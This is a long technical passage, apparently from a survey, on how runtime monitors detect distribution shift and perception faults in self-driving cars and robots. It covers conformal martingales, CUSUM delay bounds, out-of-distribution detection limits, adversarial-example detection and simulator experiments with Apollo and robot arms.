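In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) allow the algorithm to return no classifier. The algorithm runs a test on labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones. If the data pass, it returns a classifier that, with high probability, has a low error rate in the new conditions. If they fail, there is no guarantee. The data must pass with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, which rules out an algorithm that never returns a classifier.

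The test works because classifiers that fit the old data can disagree only about certain inputs. Suppose the true rule is a straight line that separates two classes of points. The old examples leave some doubt about the line's angle, so the lines that fit them disagree only in narrow wedges. If few new points fall in the wedges, all of these lines will be about equally accurate on the new points.

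In the simplest case, the guarantee assumes that one rule from a known family fits both the old and the new data perfectly. If no rule does, the guaranteed error rate also depends on how well the best single rule fits both. The radar example violates the assumption because the same echo means different things before and after the change. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for families such as linear rules and decision trees if the old inputs follow a simple distribution such as a bell curve. Camera images and deep neural networks are far outside these cases.

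A method called D3M applies a similar idea to neural networks. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe how it works:

1. Engineers train a network that outputs a range of plausible predictions as well as a main one.
2. On batches of familiar data, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions and records how often the most different set disagrees with the main predictions.
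3. In operation, it does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, for example, 90 percent of the familiar batches.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three kinds of data for which the network's accuracy was known to fall. The table shows how often it detected the change, with a false alarm rate of at most 10 percent on familiar data:

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
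|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs. An older method, Detectron, detected 82, 83 and 96 percent of these changes at 50 inputs, but it needs the original training data and must retrain networks during operation. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where accuracy had barely changed.

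None of these data came from vehicles, and D3M evaluates batches rather than individual inputs. At ten frames a second, a batch of 50 frames from a car would cover only five seconds of one scene.

The proofs cover an idealised version of D3M for two-class problems. This version searches all classifiers in some family that fit the old data. It assumes that the family contains the true rule and that the rule hasn't changed. If the main classifier gets worse, it must disagree with the true rule more often than before, so at least one classifier in the family will show the increase.

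The reverse doesn't hold, because disagreement can rise even if the main classifier is still right. The lemma that Nguyen and colleagues offer to close this gap never applies. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, plus a margin, but no event's probability can change by more than the distance itself. The guaranteed false alarm rate therefore covers only shifts that don't increase disagreement, which excludes some harmless shifts.

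D3M can also miss a harmful shift, however many inputs it collects, when the classifiers that fit the old data already disagreed strongly about some of it. The greatest disagreement may then be no higher on the new data, even though the main classifier performs worse on them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate in such cases is at most proportional to the false alarm rate. They recommend a more accurate main classifier, because fewer alternatives then fit the old data equally well.

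### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

Many monitors reduce each input to a single score and watch for changes in the scores. One such method, the conformal test martingale, ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are spread evenly, so the test places imaginary bets against an even spread. If it starts with one unit of capital and the data are exchangeable, its chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 percent. A large capital is therefore strong evidence of a change.

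But if a shift leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, the bets win nothing. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with pairs of numbers x and y, where the best prediction of y is x/2 and the score measures how well y fits that prediction. When the averages of x and y both moved from 0 to 2, the capital grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When the average of x moved from 0 to 20 and the average of y from 0 to 10, a much larger shift, the capital didn't grow at all. The new averages still satisfy y = x/2, so the prediction errors had the same distribution as before.

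This failure was harmless because the prediction intervals remained valid and no wider than before. The test also had access to the true values of y, which a monitor on the road usually lacks.

Without labels, the same failure can be harmful. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the score. He then replaced each digit in the test data with a handwritten letter that gave nearly the same confidence. The classifier can only answer with a digit, so it was wrong about every letter, but the test didn't detect the change. It did quickly detect letters chosen without regard to confidence.

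The classifier reduces each 784-pixel image to a single confidence score. The distance d between the distributions of digit and letter images is close to one, but the distance between their score distributions was close to zero. Hallberg Szabadváry proves that any fixed score can miss a large shift in this way when the observations are independent. The right score for a known shift is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of an input after the shift with its probability before, but engineers can compute it only if they know what the new data will look like. They can monitor several scores instead, but each test then needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate the same, and some shifts may still affect none of the scores.

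Whether these tests detect a shift also depends on when it happens. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a harmful shift that was present from the first observation in operation. The martingales didn't detect it, because the later data looked just like the earlier data. When the shift came soon after the start, they still missed it in many of the 50 runs. With labels, the martingales described in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) can separate evidence of a changed relation between inputs and labels from evidence that some labels have become more or less common.

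### Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, raises an alarm for any input that doesn't come from the training distribution. The engineers have examples of familiar inputs but none of the unfamiliar ones the vehicle will meet.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. For any detector that accepts 99 percent of familiar images, the new images might all be of a kind it accepts, and it would then miss every one. Ruling this out requires an assumption about what the new images will be like.

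If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, d equals one and a perfect detector exists, but the engineers still have to find it from familiar examples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can do this with a fixed number of examples if it has to choose its detector from a family of limited complexity. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves further impossibility results and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical scenarios.

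Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the 2022 result. They show that the task can remain impossible with any family of detectors, even if the algorithm may keep collecting examples for as long as it likes. They also identify assumptions that make it possible:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with enough examples? | Can engineers know in advance how many are enough? |
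|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth density for the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

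Without further assumptions, unfamiliar inputs could lie arbitrarily close to any training example or in small gaps between examples, and no finite number of examples can rule this out.

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ away from familiar ones, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and raise an alarm otherwise. This detector never misses an unfamiliar input. With few training examples it raises many false alarms, but these become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region.

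Filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. A grid with ten steps along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions, while a small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions. Practical detectors therefore often compare a neural network's internal representations of images, which have fewer dimensions than the images themselves, and measure the distance between them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such methods may do well on benchmarks because the familiar and unfamiliar images in them happen to be well separated. Engineers would have to show that the same separation holds for whatever a car might meet on the road.

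### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can look for inputs that a monitor fails to catch. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting that an image has been altered is closely related to classifying it correctly, although detection seems easier.

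Suppose a detector can handle alterations of size up to ε. For most images, this means that it classifies the original correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any image within distance ε/2 that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

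This classifier is right for alterations of size up to ε/2 at least as often as the detector is right for alterations of size up to ε. The detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one, so the search always finds an accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance.

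Conversely, a classifier that withstands alterations of size ε/2 yields a detector for size ε. Similarly, detectors compared in pairs can detect about twice as many faults as they can identify.

The proof doesn't account for how much computation the construction needs. For a neural network, searching all the images within ε/2 is intractable, so the construction doesn't produce a classifier that a car could run. A fast detector might therefore exist even if no equally fast classifier does, so the theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible. Tramèr argues that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to hold back robust classifiers.

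The theorem is most useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results of 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's reported accuracy of 75 percent implied a classifier with the same accuracy against alterations half as large. The best existing classifier achieved 30 percent against alterations of that size. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later defeated several of them.

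In results backed by a mathematical proof, the two tasks look about equally hard. One classifier has a certified accuracy of 39 percent on a standard set of small photographs, and a certified detector reaches 37 percent on the same set for alterations twice as large.

The theorem requires a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two alterations of size ε/2 add up to at most ε. It covers small changes spread over a whole image, but not a sticker on a stop sign if size means the area of a single patch, because two small patches far apart don't fit inside one patch of twice the area.

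## How long a monitor must watch before it can be sure

A single camera frame may contain too little evidence to keep both misses and false alarms rare. A monitor can do better by combining many frames, as long as frames with and without the fault differ on average. Collecting those frames takes time, during which the car keeps moving.

### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The observations follow one distribution until a fault begins at an unknown time, and another afterward. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the fault begins but seldom before. The standard method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

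For each new observation, the monitor computes

z = ln(probability of the observation with the fault / probability without the fault),

which is positive if the observation fits the fault better. It also keeps a running total W:

1. Start with W = 0.
2. After each observation, add z to W.
3. If W is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If W is at or above the threshold, raise an alarm.

Suppose a monitor scores how strongly the camera and lidar disagree in each frame. Without a fault, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault moves the mean to 1. In this case, z is simply the score minus 0.5. Here is a short run in which the fault begins at frame 5:

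| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| z | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

On average, z is −0.5 without the fault and +0.5 with it. Without the reset, an hour of faultless driving at ten frames a second would take the total to about −18,000. If a fault then began, the total would take about another hour to return to zero.

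The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which the mean rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

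### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden found how short the delay can be. Let γ be the average number of fault-free frames before a false alarm, and let I be the average of z during a fault. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Lorden measured the delay pessimistically, as the average delay for a fault that begins at the worst moment, after the worst possible earlier observations. For CUSUM, that is when the total happens to be zero. He proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

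ln γ / I frames,

and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount the proof and its sequel. In 1986 Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, not just for rare false alarms. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions.

Suppose a monitor starts adding up z at one frame and never resets. In fault-free driving, the total has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching ln γ, by the same betting argument that limits the false alarms of a conformal test martingale. CUSUM in effect starts a new total at every frame and raises an alarm when any of them reaches ln γ. Lorden showed that the average time to a false alarm is then at least γ frames. Under a fault, the total grows by I per frame, so it takes about ln γ / I frames to reach ln γ.

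For a car that processes ten frames a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means γ = 36 million frames, and ln γ is 17.4. At 0.5 nats per frame, as in the example above, the delay is about 35 frames, or 3.5 seconds. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 52 metres in that time. Fine-tuning the threshold would shorten the delay by about four frames.

A monitor that judged each frame by itself, with the same limit on false alarms, would take about six hours on average to detect this fault. Xie and colleagues note that such a rule is the best for catching a change in the first observation after it occurs, but it ignores all earlier observations.

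Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 seconds. For the same reason, shortening the delay makes false alarms much more frequent. Cutting the average delay to two seconds would mean a false alarm about every 37 minutes. The other way to shorten the delay is to get more information from each frame, and doubling the information halves the delay.

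The formula applies to any stream of data, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when a language model starts to make things up. With 3.5 nats of information per token (a word or part of a word) and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. The car's delay is longer because its frames provide less information and its false alarms must be far rarer.

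### Weaker faults than expected

CUSUM relies on an assumption about how the scores behave during a fault, and a wrong assumption can greatly delay detection. Suppose engineers design the rule for a shift of one standard deviation, but the actual fault shifts the scores by only 0.4. The average of z is then 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, so the total tends to fall back to zero even during the fault. It reaches the threshold only after a chance run of high scores, which takes about three minutes on average. A rule designed for the smaller shift would take about 22 seconds.

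*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) addresses this with a CUSUM rule for the least favourable pair of distributions within a specified range. In the example, engineers who expect shifts of at least 0.4 would design the rule for a shift of exactly 0.4. The rule then detects the weak fault in 22 seconds, but its delay for the stronger fault rises from 35 to 54 frames.

Lorden also proposed a rule that considers every possible size of shift at once. For common families of distributions, it approaches the shortest possible delay for each size when false alarms are rare. It needs more computation because it generally has to go back over past observations at every step, but engineers can limit it to a window of recent ones.

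### Frames that repeat each other

Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so each one adds less evidence than the calculation above assumes. For dependent data, the monitor should compare how probable each observation is given all the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues describe a general result by Lai (1998) that, under certain conditions, the shortest delay is still ln γ / I, where I is now the long-run average of the new information per observation.

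Suppose the scores keep their bell curve, but each score has a correlation of ρ with the one before. If the correlation fades geometrically over later frames, the information per frame shrinks by a factor of

(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, a third of the information is left, and the delay grows from 3.5 to about 10 seconds. With ρ = 0.9, only a nineteenth is left, and the formula gives a delay of 66 seconds, during which the car drives almost a kilometre. The real delay would be somewhat shorter if the fault began abruptly, because a sudden jump in correlated scores is itself evidence of a fault. Doubling the frame rate would hardly help, since the extra frames would be nearly identical to the existing ones.

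Ignoring the correlation is worse. If engineers kept the original rule and threshold when ρ = 0.9, a brief spell of glare could produce enough high scores in a row to set off the alarm, and false alarms would come more than once a minute instead of once per 1,000 hours.

If frames with and without the fault look exactly alike, as with the pedestrian beyond the headlights, I is zero and the monitor cannot be sure however long it watches.

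### Tracking a hidden situation

CUSUM treats a fault as a single, lasting change. A monitor can also use a model of how the situation develops to track the probability of each possible state of the world.

The simplest version has two states, "no fault yet" and "fault". If engineers know how likely a fault is to begin at each step, then after each observation the monitor can update the probability that a fault has begun, and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Xie and colleagues report that this rule, due to Shiryaev, has the shortest average detection delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

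Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, use larger models. In their example, an autonomous aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports where the vehicle is, but it is sometimes wrong. The monitor keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each report:

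new belief in state t ∝ P(report | t) × sum over all states s of (old belief in s × P(move from s to t)).

The symbol ∝ means that the monitor rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the vehicle starts beside the runway and is equally likely to stay there or drive onto it. The perception system then reports that the vehicle is on the runway, which it does with probability 3/4 when the vehicle is on the runway and 1/3 when it is still beside it. Given this report, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 9/13, or about 69 percent.

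Each state also has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. The monitor multiplies each state's risk by the probability it assigns to that state, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit. If the risk were 20 percent with the vehicle on the runway and 1 percent otherwise, the total would be about 14 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft would abort the landing.

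When engineers have no probabilities for some events, such as a driver's decision to cross, Junges and colleagues compute the highest risk that any pattern of decisions could produce, given the reports so far. Tracking every possible belief can be impractical, because a model with 2n + 1 states can require 2ⁿ beliefs, which is more than a million for 41 states. Dropping unlikely states doesn't solve this, since a later report may show that one of them was the true state.

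An alternative to tracking beliefs is to lay out the model step by step along the observed reports and search for the worst case directly. Computing time then grows only polynomially, although memory use grows with the length of the record. In tests with a limit of one second per report, tracking beliefs failed on all 50 runs of a landing model with 41,820 states. With a fast numerical solver, the direct search completed all 50 runs of 500 reports, taking 0.9 seconds per run on average. On a much smaller model of two robots avoiding each other, the same solver finished only 35 of 50 runs of that length.

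### Learning the model from data

The risk estimate is only as accurate as the model. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn the model from simulated runs and give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within these ranges would give.

The benchmark is an ideal monitor, which uses the true probabilities to make the best possible risk estimate from the same observations. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the new monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. The ideal monitor can still miss dangerous situations because it has only the noisy observations.

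Skurka and colleagues also prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, if the learner knows the system's true set of states. This convergence doesn't ensure that the ranges contain the true values after any finite number of runs. Under their update rule, the width of a range shrinks roughly as 1/N after N visits to a state, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N.

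Suppose the initial range is given the weight of ten observations. After 10,000 visits to a state, the range is about 0.001 wide, while the observed frequency of a transition with a true probability of 50 percent is typically off by 0.005. The range therefore misses the true probability about nine times in ten. An error this small may hardly affect the risk estimate, but the proof that the monitor is cautious no longer applies.

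The monitors were nevertheless cautious in most experiments. Skurka and colleagues tested them on six models with between 101 and 21,520 states, including aircraft landings, robots avoiding each other and a game of snakes and ladders. In one robot model, a monitor that learned single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the runs, while the monitor that learned probability ranges almost never did. On the smaller models, the monitor with ranges had a lower miss rate than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with one exception, and only a modestly higher false alarm rate. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables, so the convergence proof didn't apply.

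The ranges help most in situations that the training runs seldom reached. Skurka and colleagues built a model with many such situations, and the monitor that used single probabilities rated some highly dangerous ones as low risk. The monitor that used ranges overestimated the risk instead, because the ranges for these situations stayed wide.

On the two largest models, every method gave estimates far from the ideal monitor's. Skurka and colleagues suspect this was because dangerous runs were too rare and learning stopped too early. One of these models had to be simplified because learning the full version did not finish within 12 hours. The monitor's speed was less of a problem. On a robot model with 2,161 states, it took 20 milliseconds to estimate the risk from 12 observations, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for single probabilities.

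All of these models are small and simulated, and their observations come from a short list rather than from camera images. To model a road scene, engineers would first have to choose a set of states that captures what matters. The snakes and ladders result suggests that a poor choice can make the monitor underestimate risk.

### Eventually or in time

Another line of theory asks whether a monitor will ever detect a fault. It concerns systems that move from state to state through events, only some of which a sensor reports. Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, introduced two probabilistic guarantees that are weaker than the traditional one:

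| Property | How soon the monitor detects a fault | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Logical diagnosability | Always within some fixed number of events | Certain |
| A-diagnosability | With a probability that approaches one as events accumulate | Certain |
| AA-diagnosability | With a probability that approaches one as events accumulate | Above any chosen level short of certainty |

Suppose a diagnostic test fails only when there is a fault, and then has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in each frame. A single failure proves there is a fault. If there is a fault, the probability that the test passes in all n frames is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35 percent for ten frames and 0.5 percent for fifty. This probability approaches zero but never reaches it, so the fault is A-diagnosable but not logically diagnosable. If the test also fails occasionally without a fault, no number of failures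 proves there is one. With enough frames, the probability of a fault given the test results can still get as close to 1 as engineers require, which is AA-diagnosability.

Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, extend both definitions to sensors that miss events or report the wrong ones. Their motivation was monitoring nuclear facilities, where such errors are hard to avoid. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) proves that verifying A-diagnosability is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method for large models is unlikely to exist.

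A-diagnosability guarantees that the probability of a miss will eventually fall below any chosen level, but this can take a very long time. If a fault makes a test fail in 10 percent of frames, the probability of a miss falls below 1 percent after 44 frames, or 4.4 seconds. If the fault makes the test fail in only 0.1 percent of frames, it takes almost eight minutes. Both faults are A-diagnosable, but only the first test could help avoid a collision.

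Lorden's limit concerns an average delay, so it is not a deadline for detecting any single fault either. In the example with independent frames and an average delay of 3.5 seconds, roughly one fault in ten takes more than five seconds to detect.

On the road, the deadline depends on speed and distance. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first comes into view 50 metres ahead and the detector misses them, the monitor has about two seconds, or 20 frames, to raise an alarm.

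According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to judge those 20 frames is to add up their values of z and compare the total with a threshold. In the same example, if only one in 36 million fault-free stretches of 20 frames exceeds the threshold, the monitor catches only 17 percent of faults by the deadline. To catch 95 percent, the engineers would have to lower the threshold until about one fault-free stretch in 430 exceeded it. If the monitor repeated this check at every frame, it would raise a false alarm every few minutes.

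## What experiments in simulators and on robots have found

The proofs assume that several quantities are known, such as how often a diagnostic test passes when something is wrong. Only experiments can measure these quantities. A simulator provides the ground truth needed to do so, but on a physical robot, researchers often know only whether the task failed.

### Apollo in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo Auto in the LGSVL driving simulator, on a virtual Lincoln sedan with lidar, radar and a forward camera. They designed ten scenarios to strain Apollo's perception. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. Another recreates a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. The monitor ran its 18 tests every 0.3 seconds, which produced 1,650 samples, including the 165 used for testing.

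To label the faults, the researchers compared each module's obstacle list with the simulator's true list. They used the same three checks that the monitor uses to compare the modules' lists with each other, so the labels share some of the checks' weaknesses. For example, a missed pedestrian and an invented object can cancel out in the obstacle count, although the error may then appear as a misplaced obstacle.

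The experiment included two simple rules as baselines. One blames every fault in a failed test's scope. The other blames only the less reliable of the two modules, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then sensor fusion, lidar and camera. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these rules, for the factor graph and for the method that looks for the smallest explanation:

| Method | All 16 fault states | The 12 output fault states | Whether any output is wrong |
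|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 88.5 |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1 | 93.7 | 89.1 |
| Blame the less reliable module | 92.4 | 94.7 | 89.1 |
| Blame every suspect | 84.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The first two columns of numbers measure fault identification and the last measures fault detection. Four graph neural networks, which learn to infer the faults from the test results, scored between 87.6 and 92.8 percent on all sixteen states.

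The factor graph was the best at identification, but the other three methods in the table were slightly better at detection. All three in effect raise an alarm whenever any test fails, which detects faults well but doesn't show which module is wrong. The factor graph can instead treat a failed test as a false alarm. If it does so when the lidar list contains a wrong label, it misses the label fault and the matching module fault but is right about the other fourteen states. It then scores 87.5 percent on identification for that moment and zero on detection.

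The factor graph was nearly as accurate at detecting faults as the simple rule that reports a fault whenever any test fails. The rule was right in 147 of the 165 samples, and the factor graph was right in 146 when it judged whether any output was faulty. The published detection scores make the gap look much larger, with 89.1 percent for the rule and 76.7 percent for the factor graph. The factor graph's score is lower because it averages in a second judgment, whether any module was faulty, which was right in only 107 samples. The labels count a module as faulty exactly when its output is, so both questions have the same answer, and an engineer could use the better verdict.

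The identification scores also overstate performance, because most faults are inactive at any given moment. Antonante and colleagues report that the factor graph had a recall of 67 percent, meaning it caught 67 percent of active output faults. The published percentages imply that 146 of the 1,980 output fault states in the test samples were active. The factor graph caught 98 of these, missed 48 and reported 17 faults that weren't there, so 96.7 percent of its answers about outputs were correct even though it missed a third of the active faults. A monitor that never reported an output fault would have been correct 92.6 percent of the time, more often than one that reported every suspected fault.

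The tests were part of the problem. In a version of the monitor that combined two consecutive moments, they caught 38 to 76 percent of what they should have, depending on the scenario. The share of output faults that the factor graph caught varied even more. It caught all of them when another car cut in from the left, but only 34 percent when there were traffic cones in the lane.

### The deer

Antonante and colleagues also tested the factor graph on a scenario they had not used for training, in which a deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer but the camera module did not, so the test that compares them failed and the monitor raised an alarm. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the car hit the deer. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop.

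The alarm then stopped briefly, although the car was still heading for the deer. The deer had moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar modules both missed it, so their lists matched and no test failed. The alarm resumed when the deer re-entered the radar's field of view. A car that returned to its normal speed as soon as the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards an animal that its radar had just detected. The researchers suggest a test that keeps track of earlier obstacles, since a deer that leaves one sensor's view is unlikely to have vanished.

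They repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the first alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.03 seconds to stop. There were no false alarms, but even if the runs were independent, ten are only enough to rule out a false alarm in more than 26 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence.

These results date from 2022 and 2023 and apply to the obstacle detectors that Apollo used then. Antonante and colleagues planned to test the monitor on real road data and to add a measure of risk. Some of them published such a measure in 2023. Other researchers have since looked for evidence of faults without using a second sensor.

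### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and still make mistakes on familiar ones. In extensive experiments on widely used datasets, they found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

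A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gets 45 of 900 familiar images and 30 of 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. A detector flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar images and 5 percent of the familiar ones, whether or not the network is right about them. The detector is excellent by the usual standard, but it catches only about 31 of the 75 errors, and about 109 of its 140 alarms are for correct outputs.

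Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs, and later work has adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, points out that networks usually get some images wrong even in their training data. Dario and colleagues apply the same distinction to aircraft that land using cameras.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), another paper on camera-based landing, proposes a different kind of check because an image can look valid and still lead to a confident wrong output. The monitor identifies the internal features that the network relies on for its estimate, and rejects the estimate if those features are absent. This comes closer to checking whether the network is right, but the network could still make a mistake when all the features are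 present.

Experiments on robots in 2026 directly tested whether novelty scores predict failure. The results varied greatly between robot controllers, as the comparison of detectors for learned policies below shows.

### Finding a fault with one camera

A system with only one sensor can't compare two obstacle lists. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) instead consider what the sensor's data would look like under each possible fault. They simulated a spacecraft that uses one camera to navigate around an asteroid modelled on Apophis. The monitor checks for three faults: a damaged lens, a scene that moves too fast, and a view with too little visible detail.

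It works as follows:

1. Six reliability tests reduce the images and the motion estimates to numbers. They measure, for example, how many landmarks the camera can find, how sharp the image is and how far the landmarks move between frames.
2. For the spacecraft's current position and motion, the monitor simulates 30 cases of each fault and records what the six tests would return.
3. It compares the real test results with these simulated ones and updates the probability of each fault. If the real results are four times as likely with a damaged lens as with a dark view, the odds of a damaged lens relative to a dark view rise fourfold.
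4. In the active version, it also searches for a rotation of the spacecraft that would make the faults easier to tell apart, without straying too far from the planned course.

Han and colleagues tested one severe and one mild case of each fault. In the severe cases, every method identified the fault within 0.4 seconds, including a simple set of fixed thresholds. In the mild cases, only the active version succeeded. The passive version missed the mild motion fault, and random rotations worked less well than deliberately chosen ones.

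Six cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time and always picks one from its list, so it would misidentify a fourth kind of fault. The test cases came from the same simulator and the same three fault types that the monitor uses for its predictions, which makes the task easier than it would be in space. A car would also have less freedom to make movements that test its camera, because it has to stay in its lane.

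### Rules written with reference images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for rules such as "never enter this area" or "grasp the object, then release it". Engineers define each condition in a rule with reference images. A pretrained neural network converts these images and the current camera image into lists of numbers called embeddings. A condition counts as true if the current embedding is close enough to a reference one. The monitor can combine conditions with words like "always", "eventually" and "until".

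The researchers set the threshold for "close enough" in two ways. The first is to choose the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms on labelled data. The second is conformal calibration. For each calibration run, they consider the frames that truly meet the condition and record the distance of the one farthest from the reference image. They then set the threshold to cover about 90 percent of these distances. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the monitor has at least a 90 percent chance of recognising every frame in it that truly meets the condition.

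The first test used 100 runs of a simulated car, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. With the conformal threshold, the monitor detected 93 percent of the frames in which the car had reached its goal and 92 percent of those in which it was too close to an obstacle. These percentages are consistent with the guarantee but don't test it directly, because the guarantee is about detecting every relevant frame in a whole run. About 30 percent of the frames that the monitor flagged as too close to an obstacle were false alarms.

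In a simulated pick-and-place task, the conformal threshold recognised 88 percent of the grasping frames, fewer than the balanced threshold did. Conformal calibration is meant to make misses rarer, but it does not guarantee a more lenient threshold than the balanced one.

Kapoor and colleagues then used recordings of real robot arms from the DROID dataset. On five tasks with several steps, the monitor agreed with the labels in 94 percent of frames and got the order of the steps right in four of the five. A general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, agreed in 57 percent of frames. It was a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

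A separate test on 15 DROID recordings was less encouraging. The monitor had to detect when the gripper had released an object. It caught every such frame, but only 16 percent of the frames it reported were correct. An open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release, so the monitor reported a release nearly all the time. It scored 100 percent for the order of events, but every recording contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always output "yes" would have got the same score.

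### Promised and observed errors on hardware

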